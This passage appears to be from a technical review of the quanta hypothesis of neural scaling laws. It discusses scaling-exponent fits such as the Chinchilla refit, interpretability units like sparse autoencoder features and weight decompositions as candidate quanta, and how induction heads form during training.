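Because α is the steepness minus 1, a measured steepness of 1.24 gives an α of 0.24, with the same uncertainty of at least 0.2. An uncertainty of 0.2 is small compared with the steepness but large compared with α. Halving the reducible loss would take about five times as many quanta if α were 0.44, and more than 30 million times as many if it were 0.04.

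The clusters in this range are also very small. Even if all 10,000 tokens in the sample depended on the thousand most common quanta, the predicted frequencies would give the hundredth quantum about 12 tokens and the thousandth about one. The slope there depends heavily on how the clustering program handles such small groups.

### Checks on known distributions

Michaud and colleagues also tried the method on multitask sparse parity, where they had set the subtask frequencies to fall with a slope of −1.4. They clustered 10,000 inputs on which a trained network had almost zero loss, and the envelope had a slope of only about −1.1. The method was off by 0.3 on a task with cleanly separate skills. The measured slope was also close to the one the theory predicts for language, even though the true slope was much steeper. If the method flattened the language curve by the same amount, the true slope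 for language would be about −1.5, far from the prediction.

The error estimate of 0.2 comes from a simulation with 1,000 artificial subtasks whose sizes followed a power law. The researchers gave each subtask a random centre in a space of 30 to 1,000 dimensions and scattered simulated gradients around it. With many dimensions and a lot of noise, clustering produced curves with the same kind of sag and steep drop as the language curves. When the researchers kept those settings and varied the true exponent from 0.8 to 1.5, the envelope's slope followed it with errors of around 0.2.

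The bends in the real curves are therefore no reason to reject an underlying power law. But every simulated dataset started from a power law, so the simulation can't show whether other distributions would produce the same bends.

Even a precise slope near −1 would be only modest evidence for quanta, because many unrelated things have similar slopes. Word frequencies in ordinary text have one, a pattern called Zipf's law. Most QDG clusters consist of examples with the same correct token, so their sizes may partly reflect how common those tokens are. Random typing also produces such a slope. On a keyboard with 26 letters and a space bar, each extra letter multiplies the number of possible words by 26 and divides the probability of each by 27, so frequency falls with rank at an average slope of −ln 27 / ln 26, or about −1.01.

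This test could have counted against the theory, since a slope of −2 would have been hard to reconcile with it. But the result can't distinguish skills from repeated answers. A simple control would be to group the same 10,000 tokens by their correct answer alone and measure the slope of those group sizes.

### The exponents for parameters and data

If the reducible loss falls with exponent α in parameters, the simple theory predicts an exponent of α/(α+1) in data, which is always smaller. The best-known measurements of both come from the Chinchilla study of 2022, in which DeepMind researchers trained more than 400 models and fitted the formula

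L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and E the irreducible loss. They reported an α of 0.34 and a β of 0.28. The theory predicts a β of 0.34/1.34, or 0.25. Michaud and colleagues noted that the Chinchilla exponents were slightly closer to this relation than to the equal exponents that some other theories predict. They also looked at exponents from several other studies and concluded that the evidence was too messy to settle the matter.

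The Chinchilla fit was faulty. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 245 data points from a figure in the original paper, dropped five outliers and fitted the same formula to the rest. They obtained an α of 0.348 and a β of 0.366, each with a standard error of about 0.02. With this α, the predicted β is 0.258, about five standard errors below the fitted value, while the estimates are consistent with equal exponents. The Chinchilla researchers confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early. They had averaged the errors over the data points instead of summing them, which made the remaining improvements too small for the program to continue.

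A defender of the theory can reply that learning time need not be inversely proportional to frequency. If the data needed to learn a quantum with use frequency p is proportional to p^(−s), the data exponent is α/(s(α+1)), which equals α when s = 1/(α+1). For the refitted α, s would be 0.74, so a skill one tenth as common would need only about 5.5 times as much data. This is plausible, because the networks in the sparse parity experiment had an s of 0.81, and rare skills may be easier to learn if they reuse parts of common ones. But s is another adjustable number, so unless someone measures it separately, comparing the two exponents no longer tests the theory.

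### Trading data against parameters

In the simple theory, the loss depends only on whichever resource is scarcer. Suppose a shortage of parameters alone would leave 0.1 nats of reducible loss, and a shortage of data alone would do the same. With both shortages, the theory still gives 0.1 nats, whereas the Chinchilla formula adds the two losses and gives 0.2. In practice, developers can partly make up for a smaller model with more data. Michaud and colleagues acknowledged that their theory doesn't allow for this.

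Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested a formula that can represent both kinds of behaviour:

L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

With k = 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. As k approaches zero while the overall exponent for each resource stays fixed, the formula approaches the hard bottleneck of the quanta theory. The researchers fitted this formula to two large collections of training runs, Farseer and their own SK-Grid, and found values of k between 0.31 and 0.45. In the example above, a k of 0.4 gives a reducible loss of about 0.13 nats.

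On SK-Grid, this formula reduced the average error on the three largest held-out runs from 5.2% to 0.7%. On the seven largest Farseer runs, the error fell only from 2.5% to 2.3%, although the improvement was greater on other held-out runs. On the Chinchilla data, k was about 0.77, and the two formulas were about equally accurate. Real models thus seem to fall between a simple sum and a hard bottleneck, but their position varies from one set of runs to another.

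These fits also provide new tests of the relation between the exponents. In the formula with k, the exponent for each resource alone is α or β multiplied by k. Barkeshli and colleagues also tested the relation, using two-layer transformers they trained on web text.

| Fit | Parameter exponent | Data exponent | Predicted data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, original | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
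| Chinchilla, refit by Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Two-layer transformers | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| SK-Grid, simple sum | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| SK-Grid, with k | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Farseer, simple sum | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Farseer, with k | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

Whether the prediction succeeds depends on both the formula and the models. The more accurate formula brings the data exponent close to the prediction for SK-Grid, but for Farseer it makes the data exponent larger than the parameter exponent, which the simple theory rules out. The two-layer transformers are furthest from the prediction.

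Barkeshli and colleagues also trained two-layer transformers on simplified versions of language. The average parameter exponent was 0.50 for text generated by another two-layer transformer and 0.98 for text generated from the statistics of adjacent tokens. The quanta relation predicts data exponents of 0.33 and 0.49 for these, and the measured values were 0.46 and 0.55. The data exponent was higher for the simpler text, as predicted, but the difference was about half the predicted size.

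Small discrepancies deserve little weight, however, because very different parameter values can fit the same runs almost equally well. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) searched four real datasets, including the reconstructed Chinchilla points, for fits at least as good as the standard procedure's. When these fits were extrapolated far beyond the data, their predictions of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. The standard errors in the Chinchilla refit may understate this ambiguity because they come from repeating a local search on resampled data.

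### Explanations without quanta

Some theories predict the exponents without assuming discrete skills. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, start from the idea that more data lets a model use tokens further back in the text. The correlation between tokens n positions apart falls as n^(−b), while the sampling error in a correlation estimated from D tokens falls as D^(−1/2). A model can therefore detect correlations up to a distance proportional to D^(1/(2b)). With n tokens of usable context, the uncertainty about the next token exceeds its minimum by an amount proportional to n^(−c). Substituting that distance for n gives a reducible loss proportional to D^(−c/(2b)).

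The researchers measured b and c for TinyStories and for a collection of Wikipedia articles, without fitting either to the scaling curve. The predicted exponents closely matched those of GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style models trained on the same text, especially models with long contexts. The prediction depends partly on trained models, because c comes from their losses at short context lengths, but models with different architectures gave similar values of c.

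This is a much more precise success than the agreement between cluster sizes and the Pythia exponent. It means that a correct data exponent would not be distinctive evidence for quanta. It doesn't exclude quanta, since skills that need long contexts may also be the rare ones, and the theory covers only the data exponent.

A power law in loss doesn't require a power law in the data. Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to predict random walks on a network of about 8,000 points with about 50,000 random links. Each step was equally likely to follow any of the current point's links, and most points had similar numbers of links. The loss still fell as a power law, with average exponents of about 1.03 for parameter count and 0.75 for dataset size.

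If learning the links from each point were a separate quantum, the quanta would all have similar frequencies. Under the simple theory, a model would then learn most of them at about the same time, which would not give a power law. Gradual learning is a more natural explanation, because the excess loss of a program that counts how often each step occurs shrinks roughly as 1/D. But the transformers' data exponent is 0.75, lower than the 1 for counting, so counting doesn't fully explain their behaviour either.

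## Features, circuits and weight components as candidate quanta

If quanta exist, some part of the network must implement each one, so it should be possible to find them by taking a trained model apart. Interpretability researchers, who study how networks compute their outputs, have several ways of doing this, and the units they find are natural candidates for quanta. A good candidate would lower the loss on an identifiable set of tokens, and the model would have learned it all at once. The list of units also shouldn't depend on the settings of the tool that produced it.

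### Dictionary features

The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder. At each layer, a language model represents a token as a vector of numbers, its activations. Many researchers think models represent more concepts than these vectors have dimensions, by giving the concepts overlapping directions. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network designed to recover those directions. It converts the activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, and then rebuilds the vector by adding up one fixed direction for each nonzero number. It is trained to rebuild the vector accurately while using few nonzero numbers. Researchers call each direction a feature and the full set a dictionary. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as plural nouns.

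In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Anthropic researchers trained autoencoders to learn dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features from the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet, then checked which chemical elements had a feature of their own. The larger dictionaries included rarer elements, roughly in order of how often the elements appear in text. This pattern resembles the Q Sequence, but it is not evidence about the order in which Claude learned the elements, because all three dictionaries described the same finished model. It may instead illustrate the quanta theory's argument about capacity, with the autoencoder as the learner. An autoencoder minimises an average error with a limited number of features, so it reduces the error most by representing common concepts first.

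Dictionary size also makes features hard to count. As a dictionary grows, some of the new features cover concepts it had missed, but others divide an existing feature into narrower ones (feature splitting). For example, separate features for commas in lists, dates and code might replace a single comma feature. If the original was active on 3% of tokens, each replacement might be active on 1%. A count of features, or a plot of their frequencies, therefore partly reflects the researcher's choice of dictionary size, just as the number of QDG clusters reflected a researcher's choice. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) notes that dictionaries trained with different seeds also learn partly different features.

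A feature is something a model represents. Quanta are skills, so they are more likely to correspond to circuits, which compute several features and use them together.

### The line-break skill taken apart

One of Michaud and colleagues' gradient clusters contained line breaks in text with a limited line width. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, predicts such line breaks. In Haiku, several attention heads in the first two layers jointly estimate how many characters the current line already has. Other heads compare this count with the width of earlier lines to work out how much room is left. Later, the model combines that estimate with the length of the word it expects to write, and predicts a line break if the word won't fit.

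Ten features in a dictionary of 10 million track the number of characters so far in the current line. Each is active over a range, such as 35 to 55 characters or 45 to 65, and two are active at once for most counts. When Gurnee's group averaged the activations at each count from 1 to 150, the averages lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation. The ten features mark points along this curve, and the activations move smoothly from one point to the next as the line gets longer.

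The curve is part of the mechanism for breaking lines. Removing the dimensions that carry the count had a large effect on the loss only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the activations with their average for a different count changed whether the model broke the line.

Dictionaries of different sizes learned features with very similar ranges, although a larger dictionary could in principle cut such a curve into ever smaller pieces. There was still some splitting. Three features covered the same range of about 20 to 45 characters, but one was active at any line width, another mainly in wide lines and the third mainly near the end of the line.

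The ten features divide up a single quantity, so they should not be counted as ten quanta. Gurnee and colleagues call the needless detail in such feature-by-feature descriptions a "complexity tax". The character count, the line width, the space remaining and the length of the next word could each be a quantum, since a model might learn them at different times. But most of these are little help in placing a line break without the others, which is a reason to count the whole mechanism as one quantum.

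The skill might also improve gradually, since a curved representation doesn't require a model to skip the intermediate stages. In Haiku, five heads in the first layer give a good estimate of the count (R² = 0.93), and eleven heads across two layers give a better one (0.97). If a document's lines are 60 characters wide, or about 15 tokens, a model that can't count might give a line break a probability of 1 in 15 at every token, for a loss of 3.9 bits at the actual break. With a rough count, it might raise the probability to 1 in 5 near the end of the line, for a loss of 2.3 bits. A better count might allow 1 in 2, for a loss of 1 bit.

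Chaudhari's *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* examines how the skill develops in a small transformer trained only to predict line breaks in synthetic text. The transformer began to predict accurately during an abrupt change in training, as the curve for the character count formed. Removing the count had no effect early on, but did more and more damage as the curve approached its final shape. The abrupt change fits Minniti and colleagues' definition of a quantum as one coordinated change in what a model computes. However, every line in the synthetic text had the same width, so the transformer didn't have to infer the width from context as a language model does. The change was also slower when the initial weights were smaller, so its sharpness depended partly on the training setup.

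*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) describes a similar helix-like curve in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, so models from different developers seem to represent the count in much the same way. We would expect this if they all learn from the same list of quanta, but it may also be that there are few efficient ways to store a count. Gurnee's group showed that a rippling curve is close to the best way to keep many values distinguishable in a few dimensions.

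### Splitting up the weights

Features describe activations, but a model learns by changing its weights. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) proposed a method for splitting the weights themselves, which they called attribution-based parameter decomposition. It treats all of a network's weights as one long vector θ and looks for components that add up to it:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₘ

Each component should be as simple as possible, and the network should need only a few of them for each input. Such a component would be close to a quantum in the 2023 theory, which is a module that performs one computation and takes up part of the network's capacity. Unlike QDG, the method doesn't have to treat tokens as monogenic, because a prediction can use several components.

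The original method was impractical because it needed a lot of computation and was sensitive to its settings. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made it cheaper by splitting each weight matrix W into simple pieces, each built from two vectors:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece measures how much of the direction v is in the input and adds a proportional amount of u to the output. A second network learns to predict which pieces the model needs for each token. To test these predictions, the method removes random amounts of the other pieces and checks whether the model's output hardly changes. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) adapted the method to transformers and found pieces in GPT-2 small that corresponded to concepts such as golf and basketball.

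The largest language model decomposed almost entirely so far appears to be a four-layer network with 67 million parameters, 28 million of them outside the embedding table. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, trained it on part of the Pile and split all of its weight matrices except the embeddings into pieces. They removed unneeded pieces at random, and also searched for the most damaging removals and trained the decomposition to withstand them. About 10,000 of the 38,912 available pieces were in use, and the model needed an average of 205 per token.

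This method seems to avoid feature splitting. When the researchers varied the number of available pieces by a factor of eight, the number in use, by a slightly different count, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. With two kinds of transcoder, relatives of the sparse autoencoder, the number in use grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size. The difference comes from requiring the model to work even when unneeded pieces are partly switched on. Suppose a decomposition replaced one piece with ten near-copies, each meant for a different context. The output would be correct with only the right copy switched on, but several times too large with the other nine partly on.

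If these pieces were quanta, nearly every token would depend on many quanta at once. The pieces' use frequencies add up to about 205, whereas the derivation of the scaling law assumes a sum of 1. Two of the pieces, which together direct attention to recent tokens, were each needed on more than 96% of tokens. But a piece confined to one matrix is probably smaller than a skill. Bushnaq and colleagues developed a way to merge pieces into larger components but rarely used it, so the number of complete mechanisms is still unclear.

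The decomposition also misses a good deal of what the model learned. Keeping only the pieces judged important for each token raised the loss from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, a level the original model had reached after about a tenth of its training. This is a serious gap in the search for quanta because, according to the theory, models learn the rare quanta, which are the majority, during the rest of training.

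Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, decomposed weight matrices in much larger models, up to Alibaba's Qwen-3-8B. They paired each weight component with an activation feature and trained the components to reproduce the output of their own matrix rather than the output of the whole model. They compared their method with others on only one matrix in each of three models, but they also linked components from several layers to recover a known circuit. To test whether the components were coherent, they showed a language model four examples that activated one component and a fifth that activated another, and asked it to find the odd one out. For a matrix in Google's Gemma-2-2B, the language model succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 20% (chance level) for components found with the method of Bushnaq and colleagues.

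Cao's group got these results by leaving out the training terms that make components separately removable. Those terms protect the earlier method against splitting. The group also set the average number of active components per token to 32 in advance, so their results can't show how many skills a typical token needs.

### Features during training

Taking apart a finished model can't show whether the model learned a unit suddenly. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) tracked features through the training of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B with a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that reads several checkpoints at once. All the checkpoints share one list of features, but each feature has a separate vector at each checkpoint. The length of that vector indicates how strongly the feature is present, and is close to zero if the model has not yet learned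 it.

Most of the features that developed during training began to form at around step 1,000. Before that, the models were mainly learning the frequencies of individual tokens and token pairs. Some features then reached full strength abruptly and others gradually, which fits the weak quanta hypothesis better than the original one. Most features lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints, as one would expect if models keep what they learn.

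However, the evidence on abruptness is coarse. Ge and colleagues used 32 checkpoints, and the last eight are about 14,000 steps apart, so a feature that seems to appear suddenly late in training may have taken thousands of steps to form. A feature's strength is also different from its effect on loss, so a feature that grows gradually could still produce a sudden drop, as in Barak and colleagues' parity experiments.

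More complex features tended to reach full strength later, but the correlation was only 0.31 in a sample of 100 features whose complexity another language model had rated. Most features that depend on the previous token appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and most that depend on wider context appeared after step 10,000.

Ge's group also examined which features the smaller model used for particular skills, such as making a verb agree with a distant subject, as in "The teachers near the desk are". Removing a few tens of features was enough to disrupt this agreement. Features for plural nouns appeared before features that mark the end of a phrase such as "near the desk", and the feature that contributed most changed several times during training. Even this narrow skill therefore depends on several features learned at different times. The changes in the top feature are harder to fit into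 the simple theory, in which models add new quanta without replacing old ones.

*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) reports a similar turnover in Pythia. Features for grammatical categories replaced features that detected particular tokens, even after accuracy had stopped improving. A model can therefore form a new feature without visibly improving at the task.

*The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) reported sharper results, with features for particular concepts appearing at clear thresholds in training time and model size. Some of this sharpness may come from the autoencoders, which are unlikely to learn a feature for a concept until the model represents it strongly enough to affect the reconstruction error.

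### Recovering units from a training history

Minniti and colleagues identified the units in their three-layer number-naming transformer, trained on 300 examples, by analyzing how it learned. They estimated how much the changes to each layer's weights between one checkpoint and the next helped the model predict each word. They then approximated these estimates as a sum of factors, each made up of a set of predictions and a curve showing when the model improved on them.

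They stopped adding factors when the next one would have explained less than 3% of the original error, which left 13 candidate quanta. Three made nearly all of their progress before the first checkpoint after the start of training, and the others made theirs at various times between about steps 250 and 1,500. The step-like curves are evidence of staggered learning on this task, because the method did not force progress to come in steps. But the method required each prediction either to use a factor or not, so it could not test whether use is all-or-nothing.

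The researchers used these candidates to build a simplified model with 35.7% as many parameters as the transformer. When both models received the correct preceding words, their top predictions agreed 84.7% of the time. On new examples, 23 of the simplified model's 39 smallest working parts matched a short description reasonably well, such as the position of the word being written.

In a separate experiment, Minniti's group wrote a program for naming numbers, divided it into 20 quanta and trained a network with that structure. They then used this network to guide the training of an ordinary transformer, whose accuracy on whole number names rose from 84.9% to 94.7%. A good list of quanta can therefore help a network learn, though here people supplied the list.

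The number of recovered quanta still depends on a setting. A finer analysis of the same transformer used 22 factors instead of 13, and the factors that applied to more predictions tended to come earlier, as the theory predicts. Minniti and colleagues have not yet established whether the same units would appear in another training run, or whether changing a part of the simplified model has the same effect as changing the corresponding mechanism in the transformer.

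## Induction heads as a test case

Induction heads are the best-studied candidates for quanta. Researchers know how they work and have a simple test for finding them, and in many models their formation shows up as a bump in the mean loss. Most skills used to predict ordinary tokens have none of these advantages. With induction heads, researchers can check in detail whether the skill is indivisible, whether it forms all at once, whether every model learns it, and how much its timing depends on frequency.

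### How the circuit copies a token

Suppose a text contains the tokens A B C D A, and the model must predict the next token. If A and B are two pieces of an unusual surname, B is a good guess. An attention head compares a query vector at the current position with a key vector at every position so far. It then brings information from the positions that match best to the current position.

A single head at the second A could easily find the first A, but the token the model needs is one place further on. The induction circuit gets round this with two heads in different layers:

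1. A previous-token head in an earlier layer attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward. The position of B now also holds the information that A came before it.
2. At the second A, the induction head in a later layer has a query that matches positions preceded by A. The best match is the position of B.
3. The induction head copies the token at that position to the output, which raises the score of B as the next token.

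The rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in training. A standard transformer needs at least two layers to implement it, because the induction head uses the output of the previous-token head.

The match score also has to be higher in a longer text. If the position of B has a match score of s and m other positions have a score of zero, B gets a share of e^s / (e^s + m) of the attention. With s = 5 and the four other positions in this example, B gets 97%. With 499 others, it gets only 23%, and s has to rise to almost 10 to bring the share back to 97%.

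### The bump in the loss

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) followed 34 models through training at Anthropic, with one run per model. The largest had 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. To find induction heads, the researchers gave each model a random sequence of tokens followed by a copy of it. Because the sequences are random, memorised phrases can't help. A head's prefix-matching score is the average share of its attention that goes to the token that followed the current one the first time. To count as an induction head, it must also raise the logit of the token it attends to.

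The group also measured in-context learning, which here means how much a model's predictions improve as it reads more of a text. Their score is the average loss on the 50th token minus the average loss on the 500th.

In every model with more than one layer, both measures rose in the same short window early in training, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens (1 to 3 billion in the small models). The in-context learning score went from below 0.15 nats to about 0.4 and then hardly changed. Mean loss fell unusually fast for a while, making a bump in a curve that otherwise steadily flattened. One-layer models, which can't form the circuit, had no bump.

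The change also appeared on individual tokens. In the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, the loss on the last piece of "Dursleys" fell sharply, because the name had occurred earlier. The loss on "Potter" in "Mrs Potter" rose, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. So even the clearest candidate for a quantum makes some predictions worse. This may explain why some of the losses that Xia and colleagues tracked in OPT models rose.

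Two experiments suggest that the heads cause the improvement. In one, Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that each key could include part of the previous position's key, which does the job of the previous-token head. One-layer models then went through the change, and two-layer models went through it earlier than usual. In the other, they removed heads from small trained models and found that induction heads accounted for almost all of the in-context learning in attention-only models.

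The evidence for large models was much weaker. Olsson's group did not remove heads from them and had only about 15 snapshots of each, mostly at doubling intervals. The window from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens is one doubling, so it is about as wide as the gap between two snapshots. The group described the evidence that induction heads do most of the in-context learning in large models as correlational. As a possible confounder, they noted that models might learn at this stage to combine heads across layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other useful circuits together.

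### Parts that do little alone

A previous-token head and a matching head might each be a quantum, or the circuit they form might be one. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) examined these parts in a small transformer with two attention layers. The model saw two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then had to label one of those characters again. The labels changed at random from sequence to sequence, so the model had to use the context. It first learned to guess between the two labels it had just seen, which gave a loss of 1 bit. The loss stayed there for a while and then dropped almost to zero as induction heads formed.

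The researchers repeated the training with some computations fixed at their ideal behaviour from the start, a method they called clamping. When the model had only the copying step left to learn, the loss fell smoothly, with no plateau. Nearly the same thing happened when only the matching step was left. When the model had to learn both, the plateau and drop came back. Singh's group concluded that the sudden change comes mainly from the interaction of the previous-token head, the matching step and the copying step.

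A simplified version of the toy model shows how this works. Let the strengths of the three parts be a, b and c, and let the loss be ½(1 − abc)². The slope of the loss with respect to a has size bc(1 − abc). If all three strengths start at 0.1, the slope is about 0.01. If b and c are already 1 and a is still 0.1, the slope is 0.9, so a improves about 90 times as fast. Each part develops slowly until the others exist, and then they all speed up together.

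No part of the circuit reduces the loss much without the others, which is a good reason to treat it as one quantum. But the parts respond to different features of the data. When the researchers used more kinds of character, the matching step took longer to learn but the copying step did not. Using more labels slowed the copying step but not the matching step. A single use frequency for the whole circuit would not capture this difference.

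Theoretical work has also divided the circuit into three parts. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduces the circuit's training to three parameters and proves, under simplifying assumptions, that they always emerge in the same order. According to *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025), the standard copying task produces a single learning phase, but circuits emerge in several phases when the model has the harder job of inferring a task from examples.

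The circuit is also spread across the network. In Singh and colleagues' model, all eight heads in the second layer behaved like induction heads to some extent. The strongest achieved 98% accuracy by itself, but the model also achieved about 98% without it. Three previous-token heads supplied information to the induction heads, with no fixed pairing between the two kinds. Counting heads would therefore overstate the number of skills, and removing one head at a time would make most heads look useless.

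### How abrupt the change is

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang et al., 2024) followed the circuit's development in a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. The paper divided training into stages using the local learning coefficient, an estimate of how freely the weights can vary without raising the loss. By about step 900, the model had learned which tokens tend to follow which. It then learned common sequences of three or four tokens. Previous-token heads strengthened mainly between steps 6,500 and 8,500, and induction heads formed between steps 8,500 and 17,000.

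The last of these stages took as long as all the training before it, though it looks short on a logarithmic time axis. Preparation for the circuit also started much earlier. Before step 6,500, the heads that would later make up the circuit had begun to write to and read from the same directions in the model's activations, although neither the model's outputs nor its attention patterns yet showed any sign of the circuit. Barak and colleagues had found similar hidden progress in networks learning parity.

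The softmax function makes this kind of gradual change look more sudden. Suppose there are 499 competing positions and the match score in the formula above rises from 2 to 4, 6, 8 and 10. The share of attention on the right token goes from 1.5% to 10%, 45%, 86% and 98%. Most of the increase comes between scores of 4 and 8, although the score rises by the same amount each time. Accuracy can also lag behind attention, because it improves only when the copied token becomes the model's top prediction.

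In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) measured the coefficient separately for each head in the same kind of model. The heads' curves were similar at first and then gradually diverged. The model ended with two induction heads of nearly equal complexity. One of them mattered more for code and for patterns with punctuation or special characters, and the two began to contribute to in-context learning at different times. This may help explain why the copying examples that Baherwani and colleagues tested jumped at different points within a single run.

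The change is abrupt compared with a full training run, but not instantaneous. The window Olsson and colleagues identified covered perhaps 1 to 2% of training for large models. The change fits a definition of a quantum based on what the model computes much better than one that requires a jump in the weights.

### The same skill in other models

Induction heads recur reliably across models and training runs. Olsson and colleagues found them in all their models with at least two layers, including small ones trained only on books. Other groups have found them in Pythia, GPT-2, Llama and OLMo. Hoogland and colleagues saw similar training stages when they repeated their run with other seeds. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider trained models with six combinations of batch size and text length, using three seeds for each.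 The standard deviation across seeds of the point when induction heads started to form was only about 2% to 16%, depending on the combination.

The Q Sequence predicts this for a very common skill. But models can implement the same behaviour in different ways. Olsson's group saw signs of a second mechanism in GPT-2, in which an earlier head finds the previous A and passes on its position, and the induction head then attends to the next position. The group's own models could not use this method because they handled positions differently. A list of skills that all models share would therefore not be enough to explain how each network works.

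Model size seems to have little effect on when the heads begin to form. Aoyama and colleagues found no significant relationship across 35 models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, though their margin of error is wide enough that a model ten times as large could start about a quarter earlier or a third later. But Baherwani and colleagues found that larger Pythia models learned to repeat digits earlier on average. Their test included models as small as 14 million parameters, which may lack capacity that all of Aoyama's models had.

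### What sets the timing

Aoyama and colleagues also produced a formula for the starting point:

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

U is the number of updates before the prefix-matching score starts to rise, B is the number of sequences in a batch, and C is the number of tokens in a sequence. For the Pythia models, B is 1,024 and C is 2,048, which gives about 390 updates, or 0.8 billion tokens. Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 256 and 512, so researchers can't observe the start of the rise closely.

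Predicted and observed starting points, measured in tokens, had a correlation of 0.986. This overstates the formula's accuracy, because the number of tokens is U multiplied by B and C, so both sides of the comparison contain B and C. Predicting the number of updates for held-out models is a better test. In five such tests, each on seven models, the formula accounted for 77% to 93% of the variation, which is still impressive for an equation with two inputs, both known before training begins.

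According to the formula, doubling the batch size cuts the number of updates, U, by 23% but raises the number of tokens by 55%. This doesn't fit either of the simple rules for learning time in the quanta theory. If a model needed a fixed number of examples of a skill, the number of tokens would stay the same, and if it needed a fixed number of updates, U would stay the same. The time it takes to learn the same skill from the same text therefore depends on the training settings.

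Induction heads also start to form after fewer updates when sequences are longer. Longer sequences provide more tokens per update and more repeated pairs, but they make the right token harder to find. *The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and Lampinen, 2025) isolated this difficulty in a synthetic recall task and found that the induction head formed faster with shorter sequences. In the theory from *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, learning time grows with the square of the number of item-label pairs in the context. Aoyama's group saw signs of later formation at the longest sequence lengths and suggests that their formula may not hold there.

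Aoyama and colleagues found that training on text with more repeated pairs made induction heads strengthen faster once they had begun to form, but did not significantly change when they began to form. The experiment tested so few settings that it could have missed a moderate effect on the starting point.

Another experiment varied two properties of artificial text based on real word-pair statistics. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the same sequence, and reliability is how often such a token is followed by the same token as before. In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. Two of those four, the second A and the second E, are followed by the same token as before, so the reliability is 0.5.

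Reliability had more than twice as much influence as frequency on whether induction heads formed. Models formed them with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9, but not with the two values swapped, although repeated pairs were equally common in both texts. In the swapped case, copying would give the wrong answer nine times out of ten. A count of how often a pattern occurs is therefore a poor stand-in for use frequency. The models in the swapped case might still have formed the heads with more training.

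Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, tested the role of repetition more directly. They estimated how much each training sample contributed to a particular induction head while it was forming. They then retrained Pythia models of 14 to 160 million parameters with the most influential samples (at most 10% of the total) either removed or duplicated. Removing these samples delayed or suppressed the heads, and duplicating them sped up the heads' formation. Removing or duplicating randomly chosen samples had little effect.

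Many of the influential samples were highly repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX, database entries and strings of meaningless characters. They were spread evenly through the training data, so no particular batch triggered the change. The heads still developed to some extent when the model learned from only 5% of the samples. The models eventually reached similar scores with or without the influential samples.

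Repetition thus has a causal effect on when the heads become strong. This can happen without a clear shift in when they start to strengthen, because a head that strengthens more slowly takes longer to reach any given score.

### Function-vector heads

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by comparing losses at different points in a text. "In-context learning" more often refers to few-shot learning, where a prompt gives several examples of a task and the model completes another. For example, after "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", it should answer "small". An induction head can't simply copy this answer, because "small" isn't in the prompt.

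*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs represent the task. Adding the average output of function-vector heads to a model's activations can make the model perform the task even when the examples in the prompt have shuffled answers. The study covered 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

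Few heads ranked in the top 2% on both measures, but heads that scored high on one usually scored fairly high on the other. Yin and Steinhardt therefore disabled induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads, and vice versa. Disabling the function-vector heads sharply reduced few-shot accuracy. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling the induction heads affected accuracy about as little as disabling random heads. Induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads for the loss-based measure in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed with size. Much of the apparent conflict with the 2022 results arises because "in-context learning" is used for two different abilities.

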